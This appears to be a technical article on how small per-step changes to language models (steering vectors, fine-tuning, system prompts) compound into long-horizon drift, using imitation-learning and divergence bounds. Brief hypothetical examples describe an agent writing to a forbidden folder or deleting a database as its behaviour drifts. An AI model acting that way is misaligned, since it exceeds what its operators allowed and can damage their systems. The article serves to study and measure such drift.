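# How small per-step interventions compound into long-horizon behavioural drift in language models

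## What a per-step intervention is and what counts as drift

Long-horizon behavioural drift is a departure from a language model's normal behaviour, or from its instructions, that grows as a run gets longer. A language model generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers often adjust models in ways that change any single prediction very little, such as adding a small vector to the model's internal numbers, training the model a bit further, or putting a standing instruction at the top of its input. The difference may be invisible in a ten-word answer. But models also write long chains of reasoning and work as software agents for hundreds of steps, and every step starts from what the earlier steps produced. Over such a run, the effect of a small change could fade, or it could lead to very different behaviour.

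### How output becomes input

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule draws one token, the program appends it to the context, and the process repeats. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a tutorial on generative models as feedback systems, gives the example of a user who wants a flight to Boston. The reply, "I can do that. Morning or afternoon?", takes eleven passes through this loop. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same on every pass, and only the context changes. By the tenth pass, the first nine tokens of the reply are fixed.

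In control and reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or action in a given context. A trajectory is the whole sequence of contexts, tokens, actions and results in one run, and the horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in it.

An agent adds a second loop around the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model can output a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software around the model (its harness) runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. One user turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the old one, so commands and results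 accumulate in the input. The agent also edits files, and when it reads a file at the two-hundredth tool call, the contents can include an edit it made at the fifth.

A step can mean a token, a turn or a tool call. One tool call usually takes many tokens, so an agent that makes one error per thousand tokens errs far more often than one that makes one error per thousand tool calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, distinguishes the horizon, which is a property of the task, from context length, which is a property of the model. A harness can carry a long task through a short context by summarising as it goes. Codex does something similar through compaction, which replaces the accumulated input with a shorter list of items when the conversation exceeds a set number of tokens.

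### Three interventions that act at every step

A per-step intervention is a change that acts at every step of a run. The reference model is the unmodified model that the changed one is compared with.

Steering works on the numbers inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers and keep a vector of numbers, the activation, for each token at each layer. Attention moves information between token positions, while another component works on each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector, so anything that a developer adds at one layer carries on to all the later ones, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, write the operation as

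$$h^* = h + c\,s$$

where $h$ is the activation, $s$ the steering vector and $c$ a number that sets the strength.

In *Latent Introspection*, for example, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) build a "cat" vector. They run a model on pairs of prompts, one asking it to talk about cats and the other asking it to talk about anything, and extract the main direction along which the activations differ. When they add this vector during generation, the model brings up cats without being asked. The same vector can affect the output differently each time it is added, because its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation in the remaining layers. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about steering in general.

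Fine-tuning changes the weights instead. Suppose a company trains its customer-service model on a few thousand formal replies. Each training update moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes those replies more probable. Afterwards, "Certainly" is slightly more likely and "Sure" slightly less likely, and similar shifts appear in contexts unlike the training examples. When developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs instead of supplying them, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this penalty as an anchor. It limits how far the model moves but does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

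A system prompt adds text to the context and doesn't directly edit weights or activations. Codex, for example, puts a message near the start of the model's input that describes the agent's file permissions and lists the folders it may write to. The message can influence every prediction while it stays in the context, from the first tool call to the two-hundredth. Its wording stays the same, but its share of the context shrinks as thousands of tokens of commands and file contents accumulate after it. The natural baseline for comparison is the same model without the prompt.

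### Three routes from an early step to a late one

The simplest way an intervention affects later tokens is by being applied again at each step. The harness adds the steering vector at token 900 just as it did at token 1, and a fine-tuned model uses its changed weights to compute every token. The intervention would affect token 900 even if the previous 899 tokens had been generated without it.

The key-value cache provides another. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores two vectors at each layer: a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, the content they receive from it. The model fills this cache from the prompt, then adds one entry per layer with each generated token (*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, 2026). If steering alters the activation of token 40 at some layer, that token's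 keys and values in the layers above also change, and the changes last as long as the cache holds them. Belitsky and colleagues describe the effect as spreading vertically through the layers and horizontally into future tokens. They argue that steering at every token can therefore build up beyond the intended strength, and they propose a single edit to the cache after the prompt instead. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 36 per answer, but each altered state still remains in the cache for every later token to use.

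The last route is the text itself. If an intervention changes a single sampled word from "Morning" to "Which", the new word enters the context and every later prediction depends on it. This holds even if the developer immediately switches the intervention off and the reference model generates the rest with a freshly computed cache. For an agent, the intervention also has effects through the outside world, because a different command returns a different result.

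Steering and fine-tuning act through all three routes at once, which makes it hard to say which of them causes a late effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steer over a short span, sometimes only the final token of the prompt, and then stop. This removes repetition, but they say that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the cache from that of the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues isolate the cache. They fix the text of the first exchange in a conversation, apply the vector while the model processes that text, remove it, and then ask the model whether anyone has planted a concept. The text is identical with and without the intervention, and the vector is gone by the time of the question, so any difference in the answer must come through the cache. To isolate the text route, one could give the changed model's text to the reference model and let it compute its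 own cache.

### Why a one-step test resembles teacher forcing

Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. In use, the model bases each step on its own previous output, which is called free running. The mismatch between the contexts in training and in use is called exposure bias.

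Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this with an old problem in control engineering. A model of a machine fitted to data collected without feedback can have small prediction errors and still be arbitrarily poor in the conditions that feedback creates. A similar problem arises in robotics with behavioural cloning, where a system learns to act by predicting an expert's next action on the expert's own trajectories. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to behavioural cloning under a particular loss function, which links it to theory in which total error can grow with the square of the horizon.

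A common way to test an intervention has the same structure as teacher forcing. The tester runs the reference model and the changed model over a stored text and compares their predictions at each position. Even if the changed model would have written a different word at position 12, it still predicts position 13 from the stored text. The test therefore shows how much the intervention changes each prediction, but it cannot show how those changes would affect later text if the model continued from its own output.

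One-turn tests are a milder case because the model runs freely within its reply, possibly for hundreds of tokens. But the tester wrote everything before the reply, so the test doesn't include the conversation that the model would have helped to produce by turn 50.

Whether the changed model wrote the context is separate from whether its outputs feed back into that context. Vitenko takes answers generated by a steered model, replays them once with steering and once without, and compares the probability of every token in the two runs. The comparison therefore covers contexts that the steered model actually produces. But the tokens are fixed in both runs, so a difference at one position cannot change the tokens that follow.

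### The size of a change at one step

Two measures of per-step divergence, the distance between the changed and reference models' next-token distributions in the same context, recur in this field. Write $Q$ for the changed model's distribution and $P$ for the reference model's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

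Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens, as *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) states in its appendix. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

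$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible in some context. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the steered model gives them 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The total variation distance is half of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0, which is 0.05. With suitably shared randomness, the two models would draw the same token 95% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.65 log(0.65/0.70) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.20) + 0, or about 0.0076 with natural logarithms.

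Swapping the two models changes that figure to about 0.0072. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) does not count it as a distance. The divergence is also infinite whenever $Q$ gives some probability to a token that $P$ rules out. This can happen if the sampling rule discards unlikely tokens before the comparison, so it matters whether a reported figure was computed from the full distributions or the trimmed ones. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 0.062 in the example.

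### What counts as drift

People use the word drift for at least three things: a decline in task success as runs get longer, departure from an assigned goal or instruction, and departure from the reference model. Each can occur without the others. A coding agent that fixes the bug but writes to a forbidden folder on the way has completed its task but broken its instructions. An unmodified model that stops following its system prompt after fifty turns has departed from its goal but not from the reference model, because it is the reference model. The customer-service model with the formal replies differs from its reference on purpose, perhaps with no effect on task success. If that difference is as large at step 1,000 as at step 1, it is a constant offset. Drift in the strict sense is a departure, from the reference model or from an assigned instruction, that grows with the number of steps.

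Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that most benchmarks miss changes that unfold over a conversation because they score either final success or the quality of single turns. They measure $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$ at each turn $t$, where $q_t$ is the distribution of the model under test and $p_t$ is that of a "goal-consistent" reference. Their reference is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the user's original goal and the conversation so far. Because this is a separately trained model rather than the unmodified version of the model under test, the divergence combines departure from the goal with ordinary differences between the two models, which exist from the first turn. The change in divergence from turn to turn is therefore more informative about drift than its level. Dongre and colleagues call the measure a proxy and check it against semantic similarity and a judge model's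 scores.

Suppose a reference model and a changed model have next-token distributions that differ only slightly in any one context, and both run freely for $T$ steps from the same start. Under what conditions does the gap between their trajectories, or between the changed model's behaviour and its instructions, keep growing with $T$, level off, or close? How much of this could we predict from per-step divergence measured on fixed text?

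## Theory: why small imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Robotics researchers saw a similar problem in controllers trained by behavioural cloning, which could match a human driver almost perfectly on recorded laps and still drift off the road when driving themselves. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to feedback. The learner's actions determine which situations it meets next, so its errors can compound, and the bound on its total cost grows with the square of the horizon.

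When the theory is applied to an intervention, the reference model is the expert and the changed model is the learner. A state is whatever the policy conditions on, which for a language model is the context. The error rate, $\varepsilon$, is how often the changed model picks a different action from the reference model in contexts that the reference model produced. A teacher-forced comparison on the reference model's own text measures this rate. The basic theory assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, which is not true of a language model that samples its tokens. Later results relax that assumption.

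### One mistake with no way back

Suppose an agent makes $T$ tool calls. Each call has a loss of 0 while the run is on track and 1 while it is off track. On track, each call has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being a mistake, and after a mistake the run stays off track. For example, the agent might start editing the wrong copy of a program and make all its later edits there too.

The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. The run then pays for that step and all the remaining ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Its expected cost is therefore

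$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

When $\varepsilon T$ is well below 1, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ stays close to 1. The sum is then roughly $\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, which equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. The two factors of $T$ arise because a longer run has more chances to go wrong and more remaining steps that are affected when it does.

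The growth can't stay quadratic, because the total cost of a run can't exceed $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the same calculation and gives an upper bound on the cost of order $\min(T, \varepsilon T^2)$.

### The general bound

Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't need a constant error rate or a fixed penalty after a mistake. It needs only a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner. If the learner's average error rate on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, then

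$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University, gives the proof line by line. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the learner's error rate at step $i$, in the states that the expert reaches at that step. Now look at step $t$. If the learner has agreed with the expert so far, it is in a state that the expert could also have reached, and these runs add at most $\varepsilon_t$ to the expert's expected cost. If the learner has already made a mistake, assume the worst, a cost of 1. The chance of an earlier mistake is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. So the extra cost at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, and adding up the steps gives

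$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

The middle expression multiplies each step's error rate by the number of steps left. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expression equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, as before. It reaches the full $\varepsilon T^2$ when all the error falls on the first step, where a mistake can affect the whole run.

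Ross and Bagnell built a three-state example in which this happens. The expert starts in one state, moves to a second and stays there, making no errors. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the second state, but in the starting state it takes the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon T$. That action leads to a third state, which the expert never visits and where the learner chooses wrongly at every step. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the learner goes wrong at the start in 10% of runs. The starting state is only one of the 1,000 states in each expert run, so the learner's average error rate on the expert's states is 0.01%. Its expected number of wrong actions per run is 10% of 1,000, or 100, which equals $\varepsilon T^2$.

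The example shows that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. It is weaker evidence against behavioural cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would solve this problem from a single expert trajectory, because that trajectory shows the right action in both of the states that matter. The learner in the example has the stated error rate, but a sensible training procedure wouldn't produce that learner. This objection carries less weight for an intervention, because a developer can impose a changed policy that no sensible training procedure would have found.

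An example by Kääriäinen, which Sokolov also works through, is closer to text generation. A program labels a sequence in which every correct label happens to be the same. It predicts each label by copying the one before it, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it flips the label. Under teacher forcing the preceding label is always correct, so the program errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$. In free running it copies its own previous output, and a wrong label persists until another flip corrects it. The expected number of wrong labels in free running is

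$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which for small $\varepsilon$ is again close to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 labels, a teacher-forced test would find about one wrong label. In free running the program gets about 284 wrong.

### What recovery changes

Kääriäinen's program recovers only by a second accident. Many systems do better. A coding agent may notice a failed test and undo its last edit, for example. Suppose that a run which has gone off track returns with probability $r$ at each step, the recovery rate. If $q_t$ is the chance of being off track at step $t$, then

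$$q_{t+1} = (1-r)\,q_t + \varepsilon\,(1-q_t)$$

The first term covers runs that were off track and stayed there, and the second covers runs that have just gone wrong. Starting on track, the solution is

$$q_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^t\right)$$

The following figures are for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, or one mistake per thousand on-track steps.

| Recovery rate per step | Off track at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 | Expected off-track steps out of 1,000 |
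|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 368 |
| 0.01 | 0.95% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 0.65% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 10 |

All three systems make mistakes at the same rate while they are on track. At step 10, the system that cannot recover is off track in 1.0% of runs, and the one that recovers in about ten steps is off track in 0.65%. A tester would need more than 10,000 runs of each to detect that difference at the usual standard of 80% power and 5% significance. By step 1,000, the first is off track in most runs and the second in one run out of a hundred, so ten runs of each would normally be enough.

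The curves separate after roughly $1/(\varepsilon+r)$ steps, which is 10 steps for the fastest recovery and about 90 for the slower one. Before that point, recovery has had little time to act, so the number of off-track steps grows roughly with the square of the horizon even in a system that does recover. Afterward, the number grows linearly, by about $\varepsilon/r$ per step when $r$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. A test that stops too early can therefore make a dangerous system look harmless, or suggest quadratic growth in a system whose growth is about to become linear.

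The chain is a simplification because it keeps both rates constant. A real model might become less likely to recover the longer it has been off track, or the errors in its context might make further errors more likely. Researchers try to measure the second effect in experiments on exposure bias.

### Recoverability as a property of the task

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put recovery into a general bound. Imagine that the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Let $u$ be the most that this one action can add to the total cost, in any state the learner might reach. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on its own states rather than the expert's. Then

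$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The proof uses a series of mixed runs. In the first, the learner acts for all $T$ steps. In the next, it acts for $T-1$ steps and the expert takes the last one, and so on down to a run by the expert alone. Neighbouring runs differ only in who acts at one step, and the expert acts at every step after it. The learner and the expert disagree at that step with some probability, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total loss. Adding up the $T$ differences gives the result.

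If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ does not depend on the length of the run, and the total grows linearly. In the chain with $r = 0.1$, a mistake lasts ten steps on average. With $u = 10$, the bound is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 off-track steps, and the exact figure is 9.8. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound then grows with $T^2$. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ is at most 1 when the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, because an expert that takes over does not disagree with itself.

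The bound separates two conditions that the recovery rate combines. Recovery must be possible, which makes $u$ small, and the learner must actually recover, which keeps its error rate low in states where it has already gone wrong. A driver can easily steer a car back from the edge of the road, but a controller trained only on perfect laps has no examples of doing so.

### DAgger and correction on the learner's own states

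Behavioural cloning neglects that second requirement because its training data come only from the expert's runs. Ross and Bagnell had proposed training a separate policy for each step, each on the states that the earlier policies lead to. This works in theory but becomes impractical when $T$ is large. With Gordon, they then introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy.

DAgger begins with ordinary cloning on the expert's trajectories. The learner then runs its policy, and the expert labels every state the learner visits with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. In the driving example, the dataset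 now includes states at the edge of the road, labelled with the steering that gets the car away from it.

The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon_N$, the lowest average error that any single policy in the class could have achieved over the states visited in all $N$ rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one trained policy has an error rate of no more than $\varepsilon_N$ plus a term of order $1/T$ on the states it visits. The bound above then gives an extra cost of about $uT\varepsilon_N$, which is linear in $T$ when $u$ is constant. The result assumes unlimited sampling in each round and a strongly convex training loss. It also assumes that some policy in the class can do well on all the visited states, since otherwise $\varepsilon_N$ is large.

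DAgger does not reduce $u$ itself. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving beside a cliff, where some mistakes can't be undone but DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. They therefore extend DAgger to use information about how bad the consequences of each action are.

Researchers have since used DAgger to train language-model agents, but the bound behind it is also useful for measurement. For an intervention, the reference model serves as an expert that is always available. One can let the changed model run freely and compute the reference model's prediction in each context the changed model reaches. Vitenko's replays of steered answers work this way and give the error rate on the changed model's own states, so only $u$ remains unknown. To estimate $u$, one would have to hand the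 run back to the reference model after a disagreement and measure how much the disagreement worsens the outcome.

### When no learner can avoid the square

DAgger's guarantee might suggest that the quadratic growth was only ever a defect of behavioural cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues show that it can also come from the problem itself. They study tasks with a finite set of states, $S$, and a learner that has $N$ expert trajectories. When the expert is deterministic, cloning has an expected extra cost of at most the order of

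$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For any learner at all, there is some task on which it does no better than this, up to a constant factor. To keep the bound the same on a task twice as long, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations.

The lower bound still holds if the learner can interact with the task for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits, so in the worst case DAgger has no advantage over cloning. Some states never come up in $N$ episodes. The learner knows neither what the expert would do in them nor where each action leads, so it has to guess, and Rajaraman and colleagues design the task so that a wrong guess hurts performance for the rest of the run. This is compatible with DAgger's linear guarantee, which applies when $u$ is fixed, because $u$ grows with $T$ in the worst-case task.

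A learner that knows where actions lead can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert exactly in the states it has seen and elsewhere picks actions that make its overall distribution of states resemble the expert's. Its performance falls short of the expert's by at most the order of $|S|\,T^{3/2}/N$. They prove that no algorithm can get this gap below the order of $|S|\,T/N$ on every task, so in the worst case it grows at least linearly with $T$ even when the learner fully knows the environment.

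When a language model writes text, the effect of each action is known, because the new token joins the end of the context, but an agent running a command cannot be sure what it will return. In both cases, bounds that count states separately are of little practical use for language. $|S|$ is so large that almost every long context is new, and a model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from the contexts it has seen.

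### Why log loss can remove the horizon

A 2024 result of Foster, Block and Misra does take generalisation into account, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate it and build on it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The classical analysis counts wrong actions, whereas language-model training uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The losses of the tokens in a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text. Minimising next-token log loss therefore also fits the distribution of whole sequences by maximum likelihood, and each training text, however long, is one sample from that distribution.

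Suppose training selects a model from a finite class $\Pi$ and the expert itself belongs to the class. Write $P_{\hat\pi}$ and $P_{\pi^*}$ for the distributions of whole sequences that the trained model and the expert produce. With $n$ training sequences and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all sequences of $\left(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}}\right)^2$. The horizon does not appear on the right. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.0037, and its square root is 0.061. If each whole output is given a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score can be at most 0.061 below the expert's, whether the outputs are ten tokens long or ten thousand.

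The bound is tighter when the expert is deterministic. If the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt and the learner gives that answer with probability $p$, the squared Hellinger distance is $2-2\sqrt{p}$. This is at least $1-p$, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the answer, so that chance is at most 0.0037 rather than 0.061.

How the total cost scales with the horizon then depends on the largest possible total cost and on whether the steps share parameters. The largest possible total cost is 1 if a run simply passes or fails at the end, and $T$ if every step can add a cost of 1. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its policy class need not get larger as the text gets longer. If a policy has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of the class's size, $\log|\Pi|$, grows in proportion to $T$. Substituting these into the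 bound gives the following rates, leaving out constants and the remaining dependence on the class.

| Largest total cost | Parameters | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared across steps | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| 1 | Separate for each step | $T/n$ | $\sqrt{T/n}$ |
| $T$ | Shared across steps | $T/n$ | $T/\sqrt{n}$ |
| $T$ | Separate for each step | $T^2/n$ | $T^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$ |

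Quadratic dependence on the horizon requires both a penalty at every step and separate parameters for each step, so that nothing learned at one step helps at another. Language models share parameters across steps in training, so they belong in the rows where the dependence is constant or linear.

The stochastic column is the relevant one for language, though, and there the error falls more slowly as the data grow. One observation is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does in a given state. If the expert says "Morning" 70% of the time, an estimate from 100 observations will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and halving that error takes four times the data. Rohatgi and colleagues mention that tighter bounds are possible when the variance is small, so a nearly deterministic expert may have a smaller error than the column suggests.

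This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's $\varepsilon T^2$ bound. A 0.0037 chance of departing from the expert anywhere in 1,000 steps corresponds to an average per-step error of about 0.0000037. If the task doubles in length but the number of training sequences stays the same, the bound on the total chance of departing is unchanged, so the per-step error it allows is halved. The error rate $\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, which cancels one of the two factors of $T$ in $\varepsilon T^2$.

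### When the class doesn't contain the expert

The horizon-free bound assumes that some model in the class matches the expert exactly. This fails when a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, or when the expert uses information that the learner cannot see. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens then. They construct cases in which the best model in the class is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, but log loss selects one whose squared distance is at least of the order of

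$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 T)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance between whole sequences, not an error rate per step. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001, training on texts of 1,000 tokens could pick a model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1, even with unlimited data.

Training to minimise log loss can reject a much better model. Suppose model A matches the expert exactly, except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives every correct token a twentieth of the probability it should have. Its average excess log loss is 0.001 × log 20, or about 0.003 per token. Model B is slightly wrong on every prompt, with an excess loss of 0.002 per token. B has the lower loss, so training would choose it, even though its small errors accumulate in every text it writes and A goes wrong on only one prompt in a thousand, however long the texts are.

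Changing the loss function helps only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that adds up token-level losses, the ratio of the squared distance achieved to the best possible squared distance must grow at least in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. They also give practical modifications of log loss that nearly achieve this rate. The $\rho$-estimator instead compares the probabilities of whole sequences and keeps the ratio constant, so the training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. However, its nested optimisation is impractical at scale. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio.

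Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covering all token-level losses is limited because it relies on a case where the best model's distance from the expert is exponentially small in $T$, so the error is tiny even after multiplication by $T$. The $\min(1,\varepsilon^2 T)$ result for plain log loss doesn't have this limitation and is the more worrying of the two for long outputs.

### Learned errors and imposed errors

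The horizon-free result concerns how far learning can reduce the error, given enough data and a suitable class. It doesn't cover what happens to an error of fixed size, so it isn't evidence that small per-step changes don't compound in modern language models.

A steering vector added at constant strength makes an error of this fixed kind. Its effect on each prediction doesn't shrink when the reference model has more training data or when the run is longer. Suppose training has reduced an agent's chance of departing from its expert to 0.4% over 1,000 tool calls, and a developer then adds a vector that creates a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake at each call. The agent now departs from its expert in about 63% of runs. The training guarantee covers only the agent without the vector.

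Fine-tuning is a less obvious case because it does involve learning. In the customer-service example, the expert is whoever wrote the formal replies. More data brings the fine-tuned model closer to that writer, and the horizon-free bound limits the remaining distance. The bound does not cover drift from the reference model. The writer and the reference model may differ a great deal, and the better the fine-tuning works, the more of that difference the model reproduces at every step.

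The older bounds are therefore the relevant ones for a fixed change, and they extend to models that sample. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a policy whose total variation distance from the expert's action distribution averages $\varepsilon$ has an extra cost of at most the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. At the level of tokens, this bound is very weak. The steered model in the earlier three-token example had a total variation distance of 0.05, so $\varepsilon T^2$ exceeds the maximum possible cost, $T$, after only 20 tokens. In practice, most of those differences would be harmless, such as "Certainly" in place of "Sure". The bound is more informative if a step is a tool call and an error is an action with real consequences, because such errors are much rarer.

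Even then, a test on stored text can measure only $\varepsilon$. The reference model's ordinary runs contain few of the contexts that the changed model creates by making mistakes, so the test gives almost no information about the recovery rate. In the chain with one mistake per thousand steps, the recovery rate determines whether a run of 1,000 steps has 368 steps off track or 10.

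## Theory: how far a known change to a model can spread along a sequence

Because the reference model is still available after an intervention, a developer can measure how far the modified model's next-token distribution is from the reference model's in any context. The developer can then bound how much whole runs can differ by using two standard results, the chain rule for KL divergence and the coupling bound.

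### From one step to a whole sequence

A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Write $Q$ for the changed model, $P$ for the reference model and $c_t$ for the context at step $t$. Averaging that sum over the texts that the changed model writes gives the chain rule:

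$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{1:T}\,\|\,P_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand side, the sequence KL, compares the two models' distributions over whole texts. Each term on the right is the per-step KL, averaged over the contexts that the changed model reaches at that step. The rule also covers agents, because a tool's response to a given command in a given situation doesn't depend on which model sent the command, so the tool's probabilities cancel from the ratio.

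The average is over contexts generated by whichever model comes first in the KL divergence. If the order is swapped, the right-hand side becomes an average over the reference model's own text. A tester can therefore sample long texts from the reference model, compute $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ at each position and add up the results. The total is an unbiased estimate of the sequence KL in that direction, even though the test is teacher-forced and the changed model generates no text. Text from other sources, such as human-written documents, doesn't give an unbiased estimate.

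Entesari, Zhang and colleagues came close to this measurement in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). They added vectors just before a small model's output layer, tuned them to raise a reward score, and summed the per-token KL over reference-model answers of up to 512 tokens. The average total ranged from 0.92 to 304, depending on the steering method. But they put the steered model first in the KL while using the reference model's text, so these totals are not the sequence KL in either direction. They note that the measure partly misses how steering changes the contexts the model reaches.

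Sequence KL does not measure drift. None of its terms can be negative, so it never falls as the text gets longer. If the formal customer-service model adds 0.01 per reply, the total reaches 1 after 100 replies, even if the hundredth reply is no more formal than the first. Drift can also continue after the total stops rising. An agent that has started editing the wrong copy of a program may from then on do exactly what the reference model would do in the same context, which adds nothing to the total while the damage grows.

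The coupling bound uses total variation instead. Imagine the two models writing side by side, with shared random numbers that make them pick the same token as often as possible. While their texts are identical, the chance that they separate at the next token equals the total variation distance in that context. The chance that they ever separate is at most the sum of these chances. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result in this form:

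$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_{1:T},P_{1:T}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(Q(\cdot\mid c_t),P(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\Big] \;\le\; T\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest total variation distance in any context. The average is again over the reference model's text, so a tester can estimate it without generating text from the changed model.

### Single events and accumulated costs

An event is anything that either happens in a run or doesn't, such as an agent deleting a database. If the two texts never separate, the event happens in both runs or in neither, so its probability can differ by no more than the sequence total variation. Pinsker's inequality gives another limit on the same quantity, the square root of half the sequence KL. The probability of any one event therefore changes by at most

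$$\min\left(1,\; T\tau,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}}\right)$$

where the sequence KL can be in either direction.

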